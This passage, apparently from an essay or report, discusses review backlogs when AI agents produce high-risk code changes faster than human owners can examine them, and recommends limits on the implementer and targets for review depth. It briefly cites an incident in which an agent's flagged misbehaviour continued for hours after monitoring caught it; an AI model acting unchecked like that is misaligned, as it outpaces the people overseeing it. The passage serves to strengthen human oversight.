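Sometimes none of these remedies is enough because too much risky work arrives. If the implementer produces seven high-risk changes a day and the owner can examine four, the backlog grows by three a day. After 20 working days, 60 changes are waiting, which would take 20 hours to read. Everyone waiting for a change then has a reason to want the owner to read faster.

The team can find more people who can judge the work, or it can limit the implementer. For example, it might stop the implementer from starting another high-risk change while four are waiting for the owner. In the meantime, the implementer could write tests for those changes, split them into smaller parts or do low-risk work.

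The implementer should also wait for the owner to accept a high-risk change before building on it. Otherwise, refusing the change means throwing away all the work that depends on it, and the owner may accept the change just to avoid that. Agents can do a lot in a short time. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

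According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that sees this figure will be tempted to remove the human step. But when work needs a person's judgment, a faster implementer only makes the queue longer unless people start approving changes they haven't examined.

The company that doubled its output had a target for merged pull requests but, as far as He and colleagues report, none for how carefully people reviewed them. They recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of human review alongside any target for output. A manager who asks for twice as many changes would then also have to say who will read them. He and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which changes may be merged without human review, and keeping track of which code people no longer read.
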